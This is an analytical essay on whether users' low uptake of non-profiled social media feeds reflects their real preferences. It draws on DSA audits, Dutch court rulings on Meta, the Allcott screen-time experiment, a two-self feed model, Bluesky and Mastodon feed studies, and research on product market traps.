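The DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. Meta's auditor, EY, inspected Facebook and Instagram and found the choice of recommender system "directly and easily accessible", using nearly identical wording for the two services.

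The Amsterdam court later took the opposite view on most parts of Meta's services. The design had not become much worse in between. The organisations behind the Irish complaint recorded Facebook's menus in July 2024, a month after the audit period ended, and again in March 2025. The only change they found was that the "Feeds" box had moved from the bottom of the menu to the top.

The auditors' methods probably explain much of the disagreement. Solarova and colleagues trace these methods to financial auditing, where an inspector confirms that a control exists and works as documented. An inspector who already knows that Facebook has a chronological feed can find it in four steps and record that it exists, but an ordinary user may not think to look for it. Solarova and colleagues criticise the audits for overlooking how users experience these controls.

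KPMG, TikTok's auditor, reported that it could not get enough evidence to confirm that changing the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the audit period. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones from auditors who made claims without supporting statistics. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a platform's users can easily opt out.

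As a remedy, Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and observe how the algorithm responds. This would help establish whether TikTok's feed really changes when profiling is off. It would not show whether people can find the switch, because a simulated user only follows its programmer's instructions. To test that, an auditor could ask a few hundred ordinary users to turn off profiling and record how many succeed.

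### Presenting both options equally

Even after the Dutch rulings, Meta may leave profiling on for everyone who does nothing. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), issued as a draft for public consultation in September, would end that. The board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, wants very large platforms to present both options equally when someone first uses the service, without nudging them towards profiling, and to profile their feed only after they choose it. This kind of prompt is called an active choice, because the user has to pick an option instead of inheriting a default.

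The board bases this on the GDPR, which requires companies to minimise their use of personal data and build data protection into their default settings. The DSA itself has no such rule, and the board acknowledges that interpreting the DSA is up to the Commission and the courts. Platforms could therefore contest the point, and a consultation draft does not settle it.

The board's proposal would measure preference much better than any current switch. Every new user would learn that both feeds exist, and choosing either would take the same effort. If a large majority chose profiling under those conditions, it would be hard to attribute that to the interface. But users would be choosing between two descriptions, and might not have tried either feed. Asking them again after a few weeks with each would come closer to their reflective preference.

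### Would people use an easy switch?

Platforms can reply that most people would ignore even a prominent, lasting switch. Uptake depends on how many people want an option, as well as how many know about it and how much effort it takes. Mosseri said that quite a few people in Instagram's tests forgot they were taking part, which suggests that many users would not bother to switch in either direction.

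The reply has merit because obstacles to using a switch do not show how many people want to use it. A well-hidden switch that does not save its setting will have low uptake whether 2% of users want it or 40% do. The digital-rights groups can therefore use these obstacles to show that low uptake on Facebook or YouTube is poor evidence that people accept profiling, but they cannot use them to show that people reject it.

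Meta has fought the orders to provide an easier switch up to the Supreme Court, which hints that it expects more than a few people to use one. If it expected almost nobody to, it would lose little by complying. Bits of Freedom (2025) argues that Meta wants people on the feed where it can show the most advertising based on their interests and behaviour. But Meta may be fighting over who has the power to give such orders, since a company that operates across the EU has good reason to resist a separate interface for each national court.

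Since January 2026, people in the Netherlands have had a switch that is easier to find and stays on, while people elsewhere in the EU have had the older design. Meta could test the reply by comparing the share of Dutch users on the non-profiled feed before and after the switch changed, and then comparing the difference with the trend in Belgium or Germany over the same months.

The 4% of users whom Meta kept on the old interface might provide an even better comparison. If Meta picked them at random, they differed from other Dutch users only in the interface they saw. With around 330,000 people in the smaller group on Instagram, and uptake of about 2%, a difference of even 0.1 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the comparison lasted only about ten weeks, and some people would have taken longer to notice the new control.

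If Dutch uptake were still only a few percent one year after the change, hidden controls and resets could not be the main reason for low uptake on Instagram. People might still be avoiding the chronological feed because it is a poor substitute, or they might never think about the setting. If uptake rose several times over, the earlier figures would largely have been due to the interface.

Neither Bits of Freedom's account of August 2026 nor Fabbri's analysis gives a figure for Dutch uptake. Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control, a question DLA Piper also raised a few days after the first ruling. The Commission did not have a good answer for the EU as a whole either. In August 2025 it invited bids for research that would cover, among other things, how often users switch to a recommender system without profiling.

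Meta almost certainly has the Dutch numbers, because it cannot preserve a user's choice without storing it. Bits of Freedom found that Meta regularly tests two versions of the same interface on different groups of users to see which works better, so Meta may know how the switch's design affects whether people use it.

A snapshot of those stored choices would still not distinguish people who tried the non-profiled feed and went back from people who never tried it. Under the Data Protection Board's draft, platforms should not keep a history of users' earlier choices, which would make the two groups harder to separate. A platform would then have to count switches as they happened, without recording who made them.

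## The view that engagement serves impulse against considered wishes

Even if everyone could find the switch, people who wish they scrolled less might not use it, because people often fail to act on such wishes. Someone can spend two hours a day on Instagram and sincerely want to spend one. If a feed learns to show whatever keeps her scrolling, it may favour posts that appeal to impulse over posts she would be glad to have seen.

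The wish to cut down is common. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, surveyed about 2,000 American smartphone users in spring 2020. Some 42% said they used their phone the right amount and 0.5% said too little. The rest said too much, and on average wanted to cut their use by 34%. But people can overuse something they value, and most respondents also thought their phone made their life better, while only 19% thought it made their life worse.

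### A model with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl, and the host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely assume the guest wanted more. A host who looks only at how much people eat will treat the two bowls alike.

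Their mathematical version has a user who sees one post after another, with two selves deciding whether she goes on. The impulsive self, "system 1", reacts only to the post in front of it. If the post appeals to it, she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the deliberating self, "system 2", decides whether to stay. The deliberating self looks ahead, and it also decides whether to open the app in the first place. The model has four quantities:

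- p is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each post, that the deliberating self wants to continue. Once it has had enough, it gets nothing from later posts.
- v is the average value of a post to the deliberating self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time one post takes.

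A session has two phases. In the first, the deliberating self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each is worth v − W to her. In the second, she has had enough but keeps going until a post fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each costs her W. Therefore:

average posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the deliberating self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

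If the second total is negative, the deliberating self foresees this and she stays away.

In an invented example, W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. She wants ten posts on average and gains 0.5 from each, so a session would be worth 5 without the impulsive self. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its posts stickier and changes nothing else.

| p | Posts she wanted | Extra posts | Total posts | Value to the deliberating self |
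|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 (a visit would be worth −4) |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, her average session grows from 11 posts to 14, but its value to her falls from 4 to 1. Suppose the platform had instead left p at 0.5 and found posts that held her considered interest for longer, so that she wanted 13. Sessions would still average 14 posts, and their value would rise to 5.5. The platform cannot distinguish these two changes by session length. If it keeps raising p for as long as engagement grows, the app ends up worth nothing to her. If it raises p any further, she quits, which is how the model explains heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

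Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. The problem therefore does not depend on greed, and a subscription service with no advertisements could make the same mistake.

They also prove that if the posts that maximise engagement are worse for the deliberating self than the best posts available, then those posts are either more moreish than the best ones or hold its interest for longer but are worth less each. A long series of instructional videos might do the latter when one short video would have been enough, and it could waste the time of even someone with perfect self-control. Engagement is a good guide when no post is very moreish and all are about equally valuable. Moreish posts can also be better posts, in which case making the feed stickier helps the user up to a point and harms her beyond it. In the model,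 then, whether ranking by engagement harms users depends on the posts.

The lower retention of people with chronological feeds is a problem for critics of ranking who rely on this model. If the deliberating self decides whether to open the app, the simplest explanation is that it valued those feeds less. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves suggest that platforms look at how many people use the service as well as how long they stay.

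Critics can answer that opening an app is often as automatic as scrolling. More than 70% of people in the 2020 survey often or always checked their phone as soon as they woke up. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model and suggest adding it in later work. If habit brings people back, retention partly measures how strong the habit is. But this answer needs evidence that social media use is habitual and that people would restrain it if they could.

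### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

Allcott and colleagues looked for both. They recruited American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that did not mention screen time. Participants installed an app, Phone Dashboard, that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these. The main analysis covers the 1,933 people who completed the study.

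To test for habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using social media less made it easier to keep using it less, so the effect outlasted the payments. These participants used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

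To test for self-control problems, which they define as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance, they let a randomly chosen 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day. When a participant reached a limit, Phone Dashboard closed the app. A second random assignment determined whether the participant could extend the limit immediately, after a delay of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all.

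Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, yet 89% of the group at some point set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the experiment. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Before the experiment, only 23% had said they were moderately or very interested in time limits and 34% had said they were not interested at all, so many people who had expressed no interest must have used them.

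The limits people set would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier use. Use actually fell by less than half of that, mainly because people extended their limits when they reached them. This looks very much like impulse overriding a considered plan, though some of the extensions were surely for good reasons.

Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate how much less people would use these apps if they had no self-control problems. They took the measured 22 minutes as the direct effect. Extra use today also strengthens the habit and so leads to more use tomorrow, and including this effect raises the estimate to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. Unlike the 22 minutes, this larger estimate also depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade.

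The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through choosing limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted. The researchers expect that simply offering the feature would have had less effect. Roughly half of the time that the limits saved on the six apps went to other apps on the same phone. Participants also varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

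The brief also estimates that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while other estimates put the benefit to users at between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year for each platform. By these estimates, people overuse something that is worth a great deal to them, and someone who thought it over might well want to keep the app but use it less.

The experiment did not change how any app ranked its posts, which is its biggest gap as evidence about feeds. People also wanted to limit their use of web browsers, which have no ranked feed of their own. The results are strong evidence that people use social media for longer than they would choose in advance, but they cannot show how much of the excess is due to ranking. An audit of Twitter's timeline comes closer to answering that question, because researchers asked users about the posts themselves.

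### The Commission's case against Meta

In a press release of 10 July, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission blames "highly personalised recommender systems", along with infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. Its preliminary view is that these features put users into "autopilot mode", as it had said of TikTok in February, and that Meta did not properly assess the risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. It also accuses Meta of disregarding information about how long minors spend on the two apps at night.

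The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". If it confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Hajdari (2026), in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, puts the maximum at more than $12 billion.

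Meta disputes the findings, saying they do not take into account the steps it has already taken to protect teenagers, such as the Teen Accounts it introduced after the investigation began, according to KLKN-TV's *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive*. That answers only part of the case, since the Commission is also concerned about vulnerable adults. The legal basis is also "contestable", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026).

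The Commission says it drew on Meta's internal data and documents, a review of the scientific research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. But the release gives no figure for how much use is compulsive or how much each feature contributes. The finding also concerns whether Meta met its duty to assess and reduce risks, and does not measure what users want. It therefore adds little to the experiment as evidence for a preference gap.

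The Commission found that users can easily dismiss Instagram's and Facebook's time-management tools, and that these tools do not meaningfully reduce use. Users who can dismiss a limit when they are tempted to continue can still act on impulse. This finding does fit the 2020 experiment well, since most participants with limits could not override them immediately, and their use fell.

The Commission's remedies would also change the feed for people who never open a settings menu. If impulse keeps people in the ranked feed, the right to opt out under Article 38 helps only those who manage to act on it, and a less engagement-oriented default would reach everyone else.

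### Which wishes are really hers?

This view assumes that the wish to stop has more authority than the urge to go on. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives one reason to think so. People have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to resist the craving, so when he takes the drug he acts on a desire he has rejected. A willing addict has the same craving but is content to act on it. Frankfurt calls someone who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on a "wanton". Three people could scroll from ten until eleven and leave identical records, even if one was dismayed at herself, one was happy to waste the hour and one never thought about it. On Frankfurt's account, only the first acts against her own will.

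Another philosopher, Gary Watson, objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, and asked why it should count as what the whole person wants. The objection has force here because the woman who feels guilty at eleven o'clock may have picked up her guilt from newspaper columns about screen time.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a stricter test in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Guilt picked up from others counts only if it would survive those conditions. Nobody has ever met them, so a researcher who appeals to true preferences has to infer what those preferences would be.

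In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject that kind of reconstruction. They argue that behavioural economists treat departures from rational-choice theory as mistakes, then try to work out what people would have chosen without them. This makes sense only if each person contains an inner rational agent with stable and consistent preferences, trapped in an outer psychological shell. Nobody has shown that such an agent exists. Without her mood, habits and attention, a tired woman may have no settled view about how many videos she should watch.

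The two-self model is open to this objection. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the deliberating self's preferences as the person's real ones, so they count every extra post as a loss, however much the impulsive self enjoyed it. In the worked example, each extra post counts as a loss of 1 for the user. If we also counted her enjoyment of it as a gain of 1, the loss would vanish and stickier posts would do her no harm.

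The experiment depends less on an inner agent, because people actually set limits for themselves. But calling the excess a self-control problem still favours a person's choice when setting the limit over her choice a day later. Someone who plans her evening at lunchtime may forget how tired she will be by ten, and her later decision to extend the limit could be the wiser one.

The best reply is to separate two meanings of rationality. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purified preferences require an inner agent only if we understand them in terms of procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons. They can instead rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. Suppose a user believes that sleep matters more to her than another video, intends to stop at half past ten and is still scrolling at eleven.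 Her belief, intention and action don't fit together, and we can say so without imagining a second, wiser person inside her.

This reply seems right but incomplete. It starts from attitudes she would recognise as her own, but she could remove the conflict either by going to bed or by deciding that late-night videos are worth some lost sleep, and consistency alone doesn't determine which she should choose. For some people, then, there may be no exact number of minutes they would endorse on reflection, and the size of their preference gap would be a range at best.

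People's behaviour over the 12 weeks narrows that range a little. They had many chances to remove their limits after living with the results, and most kept some in place. This evidence comes from each person at many moments, so it doesn't depend on giving special weight to what they chose in one calm moment.

### Choosing in advance

If impulse keeps people in the ranked feed, they should choose differently when choosing ahead of time. Allcott and colleagues use this idea to separate addictive features from merely engaging ones. Users would reject an addictive feature "if choosing in advance", even though they use it in the moment. An entertaining feature also increases use, but people would happily choose today to use it more tomorrow.

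Experience with time limits suggests that low use of feed switches could understate demand for them. Allcott and colleagues point out that most large platforms and devices already offer time limits, but people rarely use them, partly because they are buried in settings menus. In the experiment, which put limits in front of people and helped them to choose, nearly nine in ten used them. Counting only the people who had found the tool in a menu would have badly underestimated the demand for it.

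But turning off personalisation has a bigger downside for a user than setting a time limit, because it changes the whole session, including the part she wanted, while a limit leaves her first half-hour unchanged. Suppose that in the worked example a non-profiled feed lowers p to 0.2 but also lowers the average value of a post from 1.5 to 1.3. Each session is then worth 2.75 to the deliberating self. She should switch if the ranked feed has a p of 0.8, where a session is worth only 1, but stay if its p is 0.5, where a session is worth 4. A ranked feed that she could stop using as soon as she had had enough would be better still, at 5 per session. Some people with a real preference gap would therefore keep the ranked feed even after careful thought.

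A platform could test the prediction by randomly assigning users to two groups. It would ask one group, in the middle of a session, whether they want to turn off personalisation now, and ask the other which feed they want from tomorrow. If the second group opted out much more often, impulse would be part of the reason people keep personalisation on. If the two groups opted out at similar rates, critics could no longer blame impulse for low uptake. Without such a test, supporters of the view can blame temptation for any failure to opt out, which makes the view too easy to defend.

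The platform would also need to see whether people stuck to their choice. If one tap reverses it, someone who opts out at breakfast may opt back in at ten in the evening, in the state of mind they were trying to guard against. A delay of a few minutes before the ranked feed returned would help to separate second thoughts from impulse. That would be long enough if temptation fades quickly, and anyone who still wanted the ranked feed would get it.

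Platforms may already have evidence of this. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching how many users choose to add break reminders to their feeds. If that number rises as the platform increases engagement, the extra engagement is probably making users worse off. The same reasoning applies to opting out. Uptake depends heavily on how hard the switch is to find, but a change in ranking does not make it any easier or harder to find. If an update made sessions longer and opt-outs then rose, the rise would indicate that some users did not want the extra time.

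## The view that an on/off switch asks the wrong question

A user's choice would be hard to interpret even if a platform removed every obstacle described so far, by making the switch easy to find, keeping her setting, and letting her choose in the morning which feed she will see that night. This is because "off" changes several things at once. On Instagram, the Following view removes the predictions about her, the posts from strangers and any ordering by relevance. She might want to lose only the predictions.

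Platforms and their critics argue over whether low uptake of opt-out switches is a fair result. On this view, we would learn little even from a fair result, because neither option offers what many people want.

### Several wishes behind one choice

Suppose a user would pay €3 a month not to be profiled, and €5 a month to see the posts she cares about first instead of the most recent ones. The profiled feed is worth €2 a month more to her than the chronological feed, so she leaves profiling on. The platform then adds a third feed, which doesn't profile her but ranks posts by topics she has listed herself. It works slightly less well, but it is worth €4 a month more to her than the chronological feed, so she switches. Her preferences haven't changed, but the platform's records now show her rejecting profiling instead of accepting it.

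The opposite error is also possible. Another user has no objection to profiling but is tired of the angry arguments that engagement-based ranking shows him. He opts out, and anyone who uses the opt-out rate to measure opposition to profiling will wrongly count him as an opponent.

Opting out shows that a person's objections to the profiled feed outweigh everything she loses by leaving it. Someone who stays may have objections too, but they don't outweigh those losses. The more useful features a platform ties to profiling, as YouTube does with watch history, the less we learn from the people who stay and the more we learn from the few who leave.

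*Safe by Default*, from the campaigners People vs Big Tech, proposes something close to the third feed. The default feed on very large platforms would use only information that users supply for the purpose, such as interests they declare and their clicks on "show me more" or "show me less". The platform would still rank posts, but by relevance, the credibility of the source and whether a post appeals to people who are very different from one another. Such a feed might still partly meet the legal definition of profiling. Sorting posts by topics a user has ticked involves little prediction about her, but working out from her "show me less" clicks what else she would dislike probably involves more.

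An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, gives some evidence that ranking by a goal other than engagement can work. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks, according to Northwestern (2026). One imitated engagement-based ranking, one was chronological, and the third used a "diversified extremity" algorithm. The second and third feeds exposed people to less contentious content than the first, and people still had a positive experience of the platform. Someone who could choose only between the first two would not have found out whether she liked the third.

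### Newest first is also a ranking rule

A chronological feed follows a rule, newest first, though people often describe it as having no algorithm. Some accounts do better under that rule. According to *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026), new messages in a chronological feed quickly displace older ones "regardless of quality or relevance". The accounts that post most therefore gain most, as in Mosseri's complaint about brands crowding out friends.

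Twitter users who switch between the ranked and chronological feeds also swap one set of favoured accounts for another, probably without knowing it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) audited both timelines and found that news outlets dominated the chronological one far more than the ranked one. The chronological timeline was also open to a kind of spam that the ranked one resisted. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the two feeds in February 2023 and found that businesses, officials and other accounts verified under Twitter's old system got less exposure in the ranked feed. The ranked feed also showed left-leaning accounts less often, and right-leaning accounts more often, than the accounts users followed would predict.

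A rule that favours frequent posters can still have good effects. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) modelled how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. Their model separates what users see from how they respond, so they could change the feed without changing users' habits. In the simulated chronological feed, an account's visibility was proportional to how much it posted. Users retweeted a little less, but they spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. The researchers also designed a feed that improved both of these measures while raising engagement, but the improvements were only about a tenth as large as those from the chronological feed.

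This simulation of retweets in political debate can't show whether anyone would enjoy the feed. But it gives people who want a wider range of sources a reason to choose chronological order that has nothing to do with profiling. Others might avoid the same feed because they are sick of accounts that post all day.

### What Mastodon users like about chronological order

Mastodon is a social network made up of many independently run servers. Its home feed shows posts from the accounts and hashtags a user follows, newest first, so its users have long experience with chronological order. For *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 Mastodon users about their feeds, and eight liked chronological order.

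Their main reason was transparency. One woman explained that after 12 hours away she could catch up on exactly what she had missed, whereas with a ranked feed she would have had to hunt for it. She therefore partly valued completeness, and a ranked feed that reliably marked unread posts from people she follows might have given her much of that.

The interviewees also saw uses for algorithms. Some wanted help sifting through posts after a long absence, and one missed having the most relevant posts pushed to the top. Another hated Twitter's algorithm but minded Bluesky's less, because Bluesky lets people create their own. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interviewees objected more to opaque ranking for engagement, and to their lack of power over it, than to ranking itself.

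The researchers then built a tool called Braids.social and tested it with ten other Mastodon users. Sliders running from "None" to "High Priority" set how much of the feed came from followed accounts and hashtags, from the user's own server and from trending posts across the network. Nine of the ten gave followed content high priority, but nine also mixed in some posts from elsewhere, which a feed limited to followed accounts would have excluded.

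Their preferences also depended on the occasion. Several would change the mix when there was breaking news or when they felt like exploring. A setting that stays off until the user changes it can't record a preference for chronological order on busy weekdays and a ranked summary after a holiday.

These 21 people had joined Mastodon, where the home feed is chronological, and Liu and colleagues say its users care more than most about algorithmic transparency and distrust corporations more. Their liking for chronological order is therefore weak evidence of how common that preference is among Instagram users. Their openness to algorithms is more informative, because one would expect them to be hostile to algorithms.

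### Controls between on and off

Large platforms already offer some finer controls, such as Instagram's Favorites list and its newer settings for topics. People vs Big Tech would add sliders for different goals, a button to reset the feed and a "hard stop" that removes a whole category of content. The group also complains that some existing buttons are misleading, because a user can press "do not show content like this" and still see similar posts.

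Few people were using such controls on most of the platforms represented at the 2024 workshop. That was before Instagram's latest topic controls, but it is still some evidence against the view that users are eager to adjust their feeds. People may avoid the controls partly because they have little effect, and partly because a user has to find the control, decide what she wants and then check whether anything has changed.

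Bluesky requires less effort from most users, because they can adopt a feed that someone else has built. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2025 people could choose from tens of thousands of these feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe a feed they built to find scientific papers posted by people in a user's network. More than 1,000 people use it each day, and together they open it over 50,000 times a week, or roughly seven times a day each. This feed is personalised, and its users sought it out. An on/off switch can't show that someone wants personalisation for one purpose but not for another.

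People who choose a feed by its description still can't see much of how it selects posts. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with identical text in Bluesky's custom feeds. In a third of the matched sets, the feed returned one copy and left out another. Copies by authors whom the feed had not shown before tended to do worse. People who subscribed to these feeds for their topics presumably did not mean to choose that.

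### Interviewing people about the feed they want

Popowski and her co-authors think that custom feeds disappoint mainly because people cannot foresee all the decisions involved. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered whether she wants sarcasm or jokes about politics. Librarians handle a similar problem by asking readers questions to find out what they are really looking for, and the researchers built a chatbot that takes the same approach.

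The chatbot, which runs on a large language model, asks one question at a time, first about the purpose of the feed, then about topics, and finally about qualities such as tone and depth. It offers examples, and after each answer the user marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The system turns the conversation into a detailed written description, then discards irrelevant posts and scores the rest against that description.

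In the main study, 400 American users of X each first described a feed in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to the interview. The other half wrote a second description, following instructions that covered the same topics as the interview. The system built a feed from each description, using up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Participants rated the top 20 posts in both feeds and said which feed they preferred.

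| Second method | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred their first description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People who took the interview liked 56% of the posts in the resulting feed, up from 50% in their first one, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. The instructions alone made no reliable difference. One participant had asked for sports news and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. When the chatbot asked which sports, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and the second feed was much better.

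An earlier version of the study, with 102 people, had gone less well. Participants added many new preferences during the interview and approved the final description. Popowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the preferences were real and that people had not thought to mention them before. Participants also liked more of the individual posts in the interview feed. Yet only 40% preferred that feed overall, while 38% preferred their own first attempt.

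The researchers found two main reasons. First, the added details outweighed what mattered most. One person wanted positive posts that would help them grow and learn. After the interview, their description ran to 170 words and dwelt on the workings of high-fashion ateliers. They preferred the first feed because it was more positive. A short description sets priorities by leaving things out. Second, the system searched only a limited set of Bluesky posts. Too few of them met a long list of requirements, so it filled the feed with poor ones.

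Before the main study, the researchers added a step where users rate how important each preference is, and told the chatbot to suggest only content likely to exist. The results improved, but other details of the study also changed, so these fixes may not be the only cause. Some participants still found the interview feed repetitive, and one who wanted Star Wars posts got more of them from the first description.

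A person can sincerely endorse every item on a list and still dislike the feed built from it, because the list doesn't include weights for trading one item off against another. Engagement-based ranking does use such weights, but the company chose them.

The interview also shaped some of the wishes it recorded. Participants often repeated the chatbot's suggestions, sometimes copying and pasting them, and Popowski and colleagues accept that people partly construct their preferences as they answer. People who took the interview also gave lower ratings to posts from their own first description than the other group did, perhaps because they had become more demanding. These findings fit Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's doubt that people have an inner agent whose preferences are settled before anyone asks.

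The study lasted a single session and compared the interview feeds only with feeds that participants had described themselves, so it cannot show that anyone would prefer the interview feeds to X's or TikTok's ranked feed after a month.

### Wishes about what everyone does

Even perfect personal controls would leave out users' wishes about other people. Someone who opts out changes only her own feed, while her friends keep the personalised feed and go on posting for it. If she wants everyone at her university to use Instagram less, she can't express that through any setting in her account.

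Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, used money to measure wishes of this kind. In the summer of 2023 they recruited American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in the main samples. They asked each user three questions about deactivating the app for four weeks:

1. How much would you need to be paid to quit while everyone else carries on?
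2. How much would you need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at your university to quit for money?
3. Would you want the researchers to deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including yours, and how much would you pay for that or need to be paid?

The answers could have real consequences. For the first question, a computer generated an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if her earlier answers implied she would accept. Overstating the payment she needed to quit could not raise the offer, but it could make her miss a deal she would have liked.

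| Average answer | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share willing to pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows measure the app against different alternatives. Write U for how well off a student is:

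value of having the app = U(on, others on) − U(off, others on)

value of the app's existence = U(on, others on) − U(off, others off)

For the average TikTok user, the first value is $55 and the second is −$24. The second minus the first, −$79, is how much worse it is to be off TikTok while others are on it than for nobody to be on it. For Instagram the figure is −$53. Bursztyn and his co-authors call it a product market trap when the first value is positive and the second is negative. A student in this trap keeps using an app that she would pay to be rid of if everyone else left too. This can happen even if she has perfect self-control, so the trap is different from the problem of impulse.

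Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in a policy brief on the experiment, *Product market traps in social media*, why users keep an app they wish were gone for everyone. Fear of missing out was the main motive for 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83% would have paid something for a campus-wide deactivation.

The experiment has a serious selection problem. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Still, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would rather live in a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The mass deactivation was also partly hypothetical, since it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants put the chance of this for Instagram at about 45%. Those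 who thought it more likely gave more negative valuations, so doubt probably made the average valuation less negative. General dislike of phones or technology companies doesn't explain the negative valuations, because students asked the same questions about map apps placed a large positive value on the apps' existence.

The students were valuing whole apps, so we can't conclude that they would vote against ranked feeds. But the experiment does show that a person's own choice, made carefully and with money at stake, can be the opposite of what she wants everyone to do. Similarly, a user might want everyone to leave engagement-based ranking, so that people stop writing posts to suit it, but keep it herself until others leave.

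Alternatives may also become more attractive when people switch together. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban took everyone off TikTok than if only they left. A non-profiled feed that seems dull now might improve if half of a user's friends used it and posted for it.

### Why a crude exit is still useful

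Supporters of the switch can accept all of this and reply that it is worth having even if it doesn't measure preferences. Someone who can't explain what is wrong with her feed can still turn it off. One of the Mastodon users who tried the sliders wanted to go back to plain chronological order for an hour of casual browsing. A switch is also harder to manipulate than a chatbot that interviews users about what they want. If the chatbot's suggestions influence what people ask for, a platform that runs it could steer them towards wishes that suit its business.

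An off switch also helps outsiders study the algorithm. Because X lets users switch between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test the algorithm without the company's involvement, by studying people who switched in each direction. The earlier Twitter audit compared how many of an author's tweets appeared in the ranked timeline with how many appeared in the chronological one. The chronological baseline favours frequent posters, but its rule is simple enough for anyone to understand. By contrast, the public has only Mosseri's account of what happened in Instagram's own tests.

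A usable opt-out switch may also put pressure on the company, because people who dislike a change in ranking can leave the feed without leaving their friends. This could be true for years even if few people used the switch, just as the right to return goods affects what shops are willing to sell although shoppers rarely use it. But the pressure depends on the alternative being tolerable, so the option of a blank home page puts little pressure on YouTube.

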